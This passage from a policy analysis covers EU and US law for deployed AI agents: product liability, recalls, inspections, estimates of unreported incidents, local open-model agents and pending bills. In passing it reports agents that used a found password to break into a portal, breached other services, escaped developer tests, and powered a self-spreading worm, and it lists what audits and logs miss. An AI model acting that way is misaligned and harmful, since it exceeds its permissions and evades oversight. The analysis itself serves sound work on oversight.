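The Cyber Resilience Act covers software. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must design digital products securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's final guidance, an app that a user installs is a product, but software that runs remotely and that the user only opens in a browser generally isn't. Remote software is covered if a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer developed it or had it developed. The Act can therefore cover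 the supplier's server software that an installed agent relies on.

These laws overlap less than you might expect given how many there are. A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's security requirements. But security is narrower than safety, since an agent can do harm while acting within its permissions. Nannini and colleagues point out that if an agent is neither high-risk nor part of a physical product, no EU safety regime requires its supplier to ensure before the sale that its normal operation won't hurt people. The purchasing agent is neither, so its supplier has no such duty.

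### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the EU market or put into service from December 9, 2026. Some sources say December 10 because the original text said "after 9 December". The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) changed this to "after 8 December". Member states must put the Directive into national law. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026).

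The Directive treats software as a product and makes its developer liable for defects without proof of fault. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of non-professional data. Neither a manufacturer that overpays for gloves nor the wholesaler that spent $60,000 investigating a break-in can claim under it. The Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't cover the example Nannini and colleagues use to illustrate it, a financial agent whose outdated data causes a client to lose money.

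A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped such victims. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025 because Parliament and Council were not expected to agree. Companies that suffer losses therefore rely mainly on contracts and national negligence law.

The Directive makes it much easier for injured people to prove their claims. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as an agent's logs. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court makes the same presumption if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The company can rebut these presumptions, but that will be hard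 without logs.

The presumption about safety requirements could be used to enforce deployment-time rules. Suppose a product-safety law prohibited any sub-agent from having more authority than its parent. If a company sold an agent that broke this rule and someone was hurt as a result, the victim wouldn't have to explain to a court what was wrong with the software. The presumption applies only to mandatory requirements, so a voluntary framework can't have this effect.

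### Three American schemes that follow products in use

Three binding reporting schemes in the United States show what data regulators can expect. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a serious hazard, even if nobody has been injured. The law keeps most of these reports confidential, so the public mainly sees recalls and penalties. In 2023 the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million, partly for reporting a treadmill hazard late. By the time it reported, it knew of more than 150 incidents, including the death of a child and 13 injuries. The case suggests that a reporting duty needs to be backed by penalties when it relies on a company's judgment of its own product.

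The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) chose a reporting trigger that requires less judgment. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, whoever was at fault. The first ten months of data contained 392 crashes with driver assistance, 273 of them involving Teslas, and 130 with automated driving systems. NHTSA warned against ranking companies by these figures. They didn't account for how far each company's cars had driven, and cars that transmit crash data automatically produce more reports than cars whose makers rely on customers to report crashes.

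Incident reports can also leave out important facts. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports omitted the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. The company's log would be the obvious check on such a report about an AI agent.

Medical-device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, but few concern AI. Babic and colleagues, writing in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, linked only 943 reports to 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 to 2023, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. The other devices may have caused little trouble,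 or the reporting form may have missed their problems. The form suits a device that breaks, and Babic and colleagues argue that it doesn't capture a gradual loss of accuracy when a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. A regulator that copied the form for agents would probably miss slow changes in behaviour too.

NHTSA's reporting trigger is the best model for agents, because a company can check whether an agent was active when, for example, someone else's data disappeared. But the reports should include the number of tasks the agents completed, because otherwise the most widely used agent will look like the most dangerous one.

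### When a change makes a new product

A safety assessment is only useful if it describes the product people are using. EU law therefore treats a product as new after a "substantial modification". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) compares how two laws define that term. Under the AI Act, a change is substantial if the provider's first assessment didn't foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar test for security requirements.

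Nannini and colleagues also describe a general three-part test from the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules. A software change creates a new product if it alters the original function, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment didn't anticipate, if it changes the hazard or increases the risk, and if someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. Applied to an agent that controls a home's heating, the tests might give these results:

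| Change | New product? |
|---|---|
| The supplier rewrites the prompt to make messages more polite | No |
| The agent starts using a weather tool that the supplier had tested | No |
| A new prompt lets the agent cool an occupied home to 8°C | Probably |
| An update lets the agent hire outside sub-agents | Probably |
| The supplier replaces the model | Depends on whether it planned and tested for this |
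| Over six months, the agent's memory leads it to choose ever lower temperatures | Unclear |

The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act supports the answer on sub-agents. Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the guidance, even a security update can be a substantial modification if it materially alters data flows or adds interfaces that outsiders can reach. Adding an outside sub-agent may well do both.

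The last row is the hardest case because nobody made a change on a particular day. Nannini and colleagues consider this the deepest tension in the current framework, which was designed around separate events such as updates. They suggest that companies save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, compare its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassess it when the difference passes a set limit. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't lawfully go on the EU market if its supplier can't trace how its behaviour drifts. They wrote before the EU postponed the high-risk duties, so this restriction can't apply before December 2027.

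A company can avoid some of these disputes by planning its changes. The FDA lets medical device manufacturers submit a plan that lists future changes and explains how they will test each one. Changes that follow an authorised plan need no new application. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A supplier of agents could list the models and tools it expects to use, the tests for each, and the results that would stop a change. Since the supplier can't list every sub-agent an agent might find, it can specify in the plan what any sub-agent may do.

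Liability also depends on who makes the change. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others or puts it into service. A householder who rewrites a prompt for their own thermostat does not become a manufacturer. For general-purpose models, non-binding Commission guidelines say that a company that retrains a model becomes its provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. There is no such threshold for changes to prompts or tools. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to a document published by IPEX, an information exchange for the EU's parliaments.

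The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Commission has also announced reviews of the EU's older, general rules on products, standards and market surveillance, which together form a planned "European product act". The act would be a natural place for a test that handles gradual change.

### What counts as a defect, and whether a service is a product

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to learn after it is sold, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it. A better version released later doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

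This standard helps with software that fails at random. A heating agent that wrongly turns off the heat on one night in 10,000 will cause about 1,500 cold nights each winter if it runs in 100,000 homes for 150 nights. Residents can reasonably expect a thermostat to prevent a dangerously cold night whatever the agent decides, even if the agent is right 99.99% of the time. A minimum temperature that the agent can't override would cost almost nothing, and a court could find the thermostat defective for lacking one without deciding how accurate the agent should have been.

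A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect was caused by software, an update, a missing safety update or a related digital service, provided the cause was within its control. But it can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was in its control. Suppliers of agents will probably use this argument often at first, though publicised incidents will weaken it, just as they weaken the defence that harm was unforeseeable.

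Most people subscribe to an agent rather than install one. The Directive's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, treat software as a product even when a company supplies it as an online service, but they don't treat pure information as a product. A digital service that a product needs for one of its functions counts as a component. The recitals give the example of a service that regulates a smart fridge's temperature. So a remote agent may be a product for liability purposes but fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Product Safety Regulation.

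Darapaneni and colleagues regard the line between products and services in US law as unsettled, with agents on both sides of it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. That was an early ruling by one trial court. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines products as goods and electricity and doesn't mention software. The Law Commission began reviewing the Act in 2025.

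### What it means to recall an agent

The AI Act defines a recall as any measure aimed at returning a system to its supplier, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A supplier could therefore recall an agent, which customers can't physically return, by disabling it remotely. The AI Office can order the withdrawal or recall of a system it supervises, but must first notify the authority in the country concerned.

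Remote recalls can reach far more customers than physical ones. The CPSC estimated that from 2013 to 2016, companies corrected about 65% of recalled products overall but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands. In 2014, the smart-home company Nest recalled about 440,000 smoke alarms because users could silence them by waving, and other movements could accidentally do the same. Nest, by contrast, could repair every alarm connected to the internet with an automatic update that switched the feature off.

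Remote repairs still need checking. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them a software update that strengthened warnings to inattentive drivers. Four months later, after crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. Because Tesla had announced the update as a recall, NHTSA had a stated defect and a remedy to assess. If an agent supplier could fix a defect by quietly changing a prompt, customers wouldn't know their agent had been dangerous, and nobody outside the company could check the repair.

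China's non-binding Implementation Opinions on AI agents also envisage recalls. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that Chinese officials call agents key forms of AI "products and services", which suggests that they don't intend the distinction between products and services to exclude agents sold by subscription from recalls. China already treats a remote update that removes a safety defect from a car as a recall, and Tesla recalled about 1.6 million cars there this way in January 2024.

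Recalling an agent takes more than updating its model. The supplier may also have to delete harmful memories, cancel credentials and stop sub-agents, and customers who have copied the agent onto their own servers must take these steps themselves. Before selling an agent, suppliers should have to show that customers can manage without it, for example by using a simple thermostat if the agent controls the heating, because it is too late to find out during a recall.

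### A resident harmed by a cold night

Suppose a German company sells a smart thermostat with a built-in agent that controls a gas boiler. The company ships it to a shop in January 2027, and an 81-year-old woman who lives alone buys it. To reduce her bill, the agent hires a sub-agent from an American energy-saving company and lets it change the heating schedule. One freezing night in February, the sub-agent treats a cancelled trip in her calendar as still planned and turns the boiler off. By morning she has hypothermia, and a burst pipe has ruined her furniture.

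| Instrument | Thermostat company | Sub-agent's company | What the resident gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Must tell her that she is dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious | Probably no duty | No compensation |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Reports the accident, warns customers and corrects the fault | Probably no duty, since it sells only software | In a recall, a choice of remedies for the thermostat |
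| Cyber Resilience Act | Reports only if the event was a severe security incident | Probably no duty, since its software runs remotely | No compensation |
| Product Liability Directive | Pays if the thermostat was defective | Pays if the sub-agent was defective | Compensation for her injury and furniture |

The AI Act adds little because the thermostat probably isn't high-risk, and the high-risk rules haven't started. Under the amended Act, AI that only provides automation or convenience isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety, as this failure plainly did. But to be high-risk, the AI must also be part of a product that needs an outside safety check under listed EU laws, and a separate thermostat probably doesn't need one. If a boiler manufacturer built the same agent into its gas boilers, the agent could become high-risk in August 2028. An agent that served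 as a safety component in a town's heating network could fall under the rules for critical infrastructure in December 2027.

The General Product Safety Regulation does most to protect other customers. Laws on specific products, such as radio equipment, take precedence for the risks they cover, but the Regulation's duty to report the accident still applies. The thermostat company could block all outside sub-agents with a remote update and tell its customers why. The Cyber Resilience Act would matter more if an attacker had tricked the sub-agent. After December 2027, the Act will also require the thermostat company to control access to its product. The sub-agent's server would probably stay outside the Act because the thermostat company neither developed nor commissioned it.

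The woman's best claim is under the Product Liability Directive. She could argue that it is an obvious malfunction for heating to turn itself off in freezing weather while someone is at home. If the court agreed, it would presume a defect. She could also request both companies' logs. If both companies are liable, she can recover the full amount from either, and they settle the shares between themselves. Neither can rely on contract terms that limit its liability to her. If a property company owns the flat, it can't claim for the pipe under the Directive, because only natural persons can.

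Which law applies could also depend on when the manufacturer first supplied the thermostat. If the manufacturer had shipped it to the shop in November 2026, the old rules would probably apply, even though the woman bought it in January. She might then argue that a later update, such as one letting the agent hire sub-agents, had substantially modified the thermostat.

The thermostat company's responsibility for the sub-agent is less certain. It is liable for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the connection. Under the recitals, merely making a connection technically possible isn't consent. Here no person at the company chose the sub-agent, and the company's own agent can't legally consent to anything. A court could decide that the company authorised the connection by designing an agent that hires other agents, or that it only made the connection possible. The woman could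 avoid this question by arguing that the thermostat itself was defective because it let outside software turn the heating off with no minimum temperature.

Not every victim will have such an argument, so legislators could treat a company as having authorised any sub-agent its agent selects. The company would then be responsible for third-party software, but it could restrict its agent to suppliers it has checked, which an 81-year-old customer can't do. The rule wouldn't need to cover a sub-agent that the customer had found and connected herself.

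## Checking compliance and measuring whether the rules work

A law could require the thermostat company to let its agent hire only sub-agents that the company has checked. To check compliance, an inspector has to examine the running software, because a written policy may list four approved suppliers while the software lets the agent hire from anyone. The inspector also has to examine the running software to check the manufacturer's $5,000 cap on orders.

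### What an inspector can check

| Check | Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permission settings | Compare the written limits with the live settings, then attempt a forbidden action | Passwords the agent has found for itself |
| Sample of the log | Draw records at random and match them with bank and email records | Rare violations, and actions the software never logged |
| Stop drill | Start a test task with sub-agents, stop it, and look for anything still running | Agents hired from other companies |
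| Incident reports | Compare them with complaints, news reports and other companies' logs | Incidents that no outsider noticed |

Permission settings are the easiest to check, but a company can tighten them the day before an inspection. The inspector should therefore also ask for the history of changes and test the limits, for example by having an agent with a $5,000 limit try to place a $5,001 order with a dummy supplier.

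Sampling a log works well for common faults. An inspector who draws 300 records at random and finds no violations can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records break a rule, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, that could still mean as many as nine violations a day. The break-in at the wholesaler's portal began with one login among many thousands of records, and a random sample would almost certainly miss it. An inspector would do better to read every login to an unfamiliar site and every payment to a new account, and to sample only the routine actions. The inspector should also choose the sample, because a company's own selection can mislead. METR, for example, substantially revised its report on the Hugging Face break-in after OpenAI gave it a broader set of transcripts.

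Auditors learn too little if they can only prompt a system and read its answers. CDT (2025), an American digital-rights group, cites research in which Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits also need information about how developers trained a system and how people deploy it. An auditor who only chats with the purchasing agent won't discover that it can read old passwords unless the agent happens to mention one.

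An inspector can find missing reports by starting from victims' statements and looking for the matching reports. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed its break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about its agent's breach of the Australian health portal. However, a missing report doesn't prove a violation. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident, but the scope of that duty is disputed.

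### Who has the power and the staff

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models, request access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit using these powers has 36 people. The first information requests went to more than 30 providers. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but requires more resources, expertise and political backing.

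These powers don't extend to the glove manufacturer. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply, but they probably won't supervise an ordinary purchasing agent either.

American states will get most of their information from developers. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's attorney general enforces the RAISE Act, and injured people can't sue under it. A company harmed by an agent therefore has to rely on ordinary negligence law or on whether the attorney general chooses to act.

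The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds outside auditors, but only by agreement. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

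The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out a similar problem in OpenAI's proposed federal framework. The framework's evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and third-party audits all relied on methods and documents that did not yet exist. If each of the six companies picks its own auditor and the auditor picks its own method, readers won't be able to compare the results. An auditor that wants to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient.

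The standards due in January could reduce both problems by requiring auditors to inspect agents that the company runs internally, draw their own samples, and send serious findings to the government as well as to the client. Even then, nobody would audit the glove manufacturer. If anyone checks its agent, it will probably be an insurer or a large customer with a contractual right to do so.

### What is known about agents in use

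An authority deciding where to send inspectors needs to know how many agents there are and what they can do. Nobody has a full count, but two studies give partial answers.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, counted tools that agents can use. Most large agent developers support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Programmers publish small programs called MCP servers, each offering one or more tools. Stein collected 73,338 possible servers, mainly from the code-sharing site GitHub, and filtered them down to 19,388 real ones with 177,436 tools. An AI model then sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Fourteen experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

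Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Software development still accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads.

Downloads indicate interest in a tool but don't measure how often agents use it. Stein found download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and had to treat each installation as one use of every tool on the server. The study also covers only public tools and would omit private ones, such as the manufacturer's connection to its own ledger, so its total is a minimum.

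The growth of general-purpose tools may matter most to people writing rules. Tools that control a browser or a whole computer, or run any code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. It is easy to write a rule about a tool that transfers cryptocurrency, but an agent with a browser can make the same transfer and also order gloves or log in to a portal. Lists of permitted tools will therefore restrain agents less as general-purpose tools spread. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate consequential actions such as large transfers, whichever tool the agent uses.

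*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 prominent agent products, chosen from 95 candidates. The facts come from public documents, with a cutoff of December 31, 2025. The researchers did not test the agents' behaviour. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and four made substantive comments.

| Feature in public documents | Agents out of 30 |
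|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Stable technical details by which websites can recognise it | 7 |
| A safety document about the agent itself, beyond its model | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |
| Cryptographically signed web requests | 1 |

Of the 240 entries on safety, 135 were empty. A company may have a safeguard and not describe it, so an empty entry doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing. But a customer choosing an agent can't rely on a safeguard that its supplier doesn't mention. Four of the agents operated autonomously and had no documented way to be stopped.

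Nearly all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so model-level rules have the advantage that they can cover most prominent agents by regulating three developers. But stop buttons, logs and identifiers belong to the product built around the model, so two agents on the same model can differ in all of them. The law can cover these features only if system providers have duties of their own.

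The Index partly supports Desai and Riedl's view that existing institutions and ordinary engineering already constrain agents. Two-thirds of the agents had a documented stop mechanism, although no general law required one. The figures for outside testing and identification don't support the view. Smaller suppliers may do worse, because the Index selected agents for public attention, high company value or a prominent developer.

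Neither study counts how many tasks agents complete, which regulators would need to turn incident counts into rates.

### Estimating unreported incidents

Regulators also need to estimate how many incidents they never hear about. One method is capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method also works with two lists of incidents, by counting how many appear on both.

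In an invented year, companies report 40 incidents to a regulator. Journalists and victims independently describe 30, and 12 of these are also among the company reports. The reporting system therefore caught 12 of the 30, or 40%. If it caught 40% of all incidents, its 40 reports came from a total of 100. In general, with n₁ and n₂ incidents in the two lists and m in both,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

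Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so an estimated 42 appear in neither. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 97 incidents, with a 95% range of about 65 to 129.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. The next table keeps the lists at 40 and 30 incidents and changes only the overlap.

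| How the lists relate | In both | Seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | 58 | 100 |
| Journalists follow up on company reports | 24 | 46 | 50 |
| Journalists ignore what companies have already disclosed | 6 | 64 | 200 |

The first kind of dependence makes the estimate too low, and the second makes it too high. For agents, the estimate will probably be too low, because a spectacular break-in is likely to appear on both lists, while an incident in which an agent quietly copied a price list may appear on neither. If another 100 incidents happened where neither companies nor journalists could notice them, the true total would be 200, but the formula would still give 100.

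Random inspections would provide a better second list. If an authority picks companies at random and searches their logs, the incidents it finds don't depend on what the companies have reported. Inspections would still miss anything the logs don't contain. Someone also has to identify which incidents appear on both lists, and the anonymised summaries that American states plan to issue will make that hard for outsiders. The authority with the full reports should do the matching, using the same definition of an incident for both lists.

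Estimates like these could show whether a rule works when a simple count would mislead. Suppose agents complete 10 million tasks in the first year, with an estimated 100 incidents, of which 58 are known. In the second year they complete 20 million tasks, and the two lists contain 60 and 40 incidents, with 30 in common. The estimated total has fallen from 100 to 80, and the rate from 10 to 4 per million tasks. The number of known incidents has risen from 58 to 70 because companies are reporting a larger share of incidents, but a simple count would make the rule look like a failure.

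A lower rate doesn't prove that the rule caused the improvement, since models may have become more reliable anyway. Comparing places that adopt a rule at different times would help. Kesari's research on data-breach laws used such differences between American states, and the staggered start of rules for agents may allow the same comparison.

### Agents that run on someone's own computer

Both lists are likely to fail when a person downloads an open model and runs an agent at home. The model's developer receives none of the agent's requests, no hosting platform has an account for the person, and the person may keep no log. An incident is discovered only if the victim notices it, and even then the victim may not know an agent was involved.

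*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab, examines this gap in New York's RAISE Act. It cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the escapes from developers' tests.

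The RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, identifies frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them. The memo argues that such thresholds can't account for agents, and that an agent's autonomy, tools and the setting it runs in would be better criteria. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final law leaves out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. Distillation is a common way to make a capable model small enough for an ordinary computer, so the exclusion widens the gap in coverage.

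Because developers can't observe incidents with open models, Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. They also want to make reporting less burdensome, because the law gives some companies a reason to avoid it. This would work for honest businesses such as the glove manufacturer, which could still keep logs and report a break-in if it ran an open model on its own server. But it would do little about a thief who runs the same model to steal price lists, so other parties have to be able to stop the agent in such cases.

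| Level | What it can do | Weakness against a local agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model before release and train it to refuse break-ins | Can't recall copies, and users can train the refusals away |
| Host | Identify the customer and shut down the machine | The agent may not use one |
| Payment system | Cap, delay or refuse payments by unidentified agents | Doesn't stop data theft, and cryptocurrencies can avoid it |
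| Service the agent contacts | Require stronger logins, limit requests, refuse unidentified agents | Potential victims pay, and an agent can pose as a person |

Controls at the service an agent contacts offer the most protection, because they work regardless of who runs the agent or which model it uses. If the wholesaler's portal had required a code from a phone as well as a password, the password in the old email would not have been enough to log in. Refusing unidentified agents is less reliable. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents in their Index look to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser, even though they are commercial products with known suppliers.

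It seems unfair to make a small wholesaler pay for protection against other people's agents. The law could shift some of the cost by requiring companies that sell software for online shops and customer portals to turn on strong logins and request limits by default. Banks already check payments, so adding payment limits would cost them comparatively little. Developers of open models should do most of their testing before release, because they can't recall a model afterwards. Hosts still matter because large operations need more computing power than most people have at home. Whoever runs a local agent should be liable for what it does, although liability only helps once someone has traced the agent to them.

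### Whether existing law is enough

In September 2026, after several companies' models had escaped from tests, a European Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. On this view, the law already covers testing and only needs to be enforced.

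Lawyers and researchers whom Soares interviewed were less sure. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel thinks it is still unsettled what the AI Office can do before a model is released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin considers market restrictions one of the Act's strongest tools, but notes that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model. He would rather know which powers can prevent the next incident. Regulators could, for example, clarify whether they may restrict a model's internet access until its provider has solved a safety problem.

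LawAI proposes interpreting the duty to report according to its purpose and giving companies stronger incentives to report voluntarily. This would not require a new statute, but a company could challenge the interpretation in court. Amending the Act would take longer but would settle the question more firmly.

The Commission's claim is strongest for released models that pose systemic risk, although nobody yet knows how well the AI Office's new powers over them work. For models in testing, the claim depends on a disputed reading of the Act. It is weakest for ordinary deployed agents, and more staff at the AI Office wouldn't change that. A systemic-risk provider's duties don't limit what the manufacturer lets its purchasing agent do, and no official inspects the agent's permissions or logs.

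### What three bills in Congress would add

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates the first version of the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* states the bill's purpose as federal oversight of both the "development and deployment" of frontier AI, but the main duties fall on developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes three tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports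 and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The largest developers, roughly five companies, must also retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation supports this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. The verification organisation would judge whether a developer's framework, if followed, adequately reduces catastrophic risk. That is a much narrower question than whether agents built on the model stay within their permissions.

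The July version also included emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million per day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An order that took a model out of service could also stop every agent that depends on it, so deployers would need a fallback. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on developers. The revised version drops this restriction for stronger state laws and, according to Transformer, sets no binding federal safety standards.

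Senator Adam Schiff announced the **MONITOR Act** on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would mostly affect deployed agents indirectly, through the models they run on. In September, Schiff had also called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). These monitors could watch agents that a developer uses internally, which approval before release would not cover.

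**The SAFE AI Act.** *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers as parts of the bill. According to Transformer, the discussion draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

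That liability rule would add the most for people harmed by agents. The wholesaler could seek its $60,000 from the model's developer, which can probably pay and can correct the model for every customer. But the developer might reasonably object that the manufacturer had left the password where the agent could find it. The final text would have to specify how a deployer's carelessness affects the claim and whether the rule covers agents built on smaller or open models.

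None of the three proposals appears to set permissions for deployed agents, limit sub-agents or require deployers to keep logs. Senator Mark Warner's separate AI AGENT Act proposal comes closer. It would require a consumer's agent with access to email, shopping accounts and credit cards to act in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a trustee puts a client's interests first (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The proposal also mentions privacy and security risks to the services that agents access, so it might protect an online shop as well as its customer. The manufacturer's purchasing agent might still fall outside it, since that agent serves a business and not a consumer.
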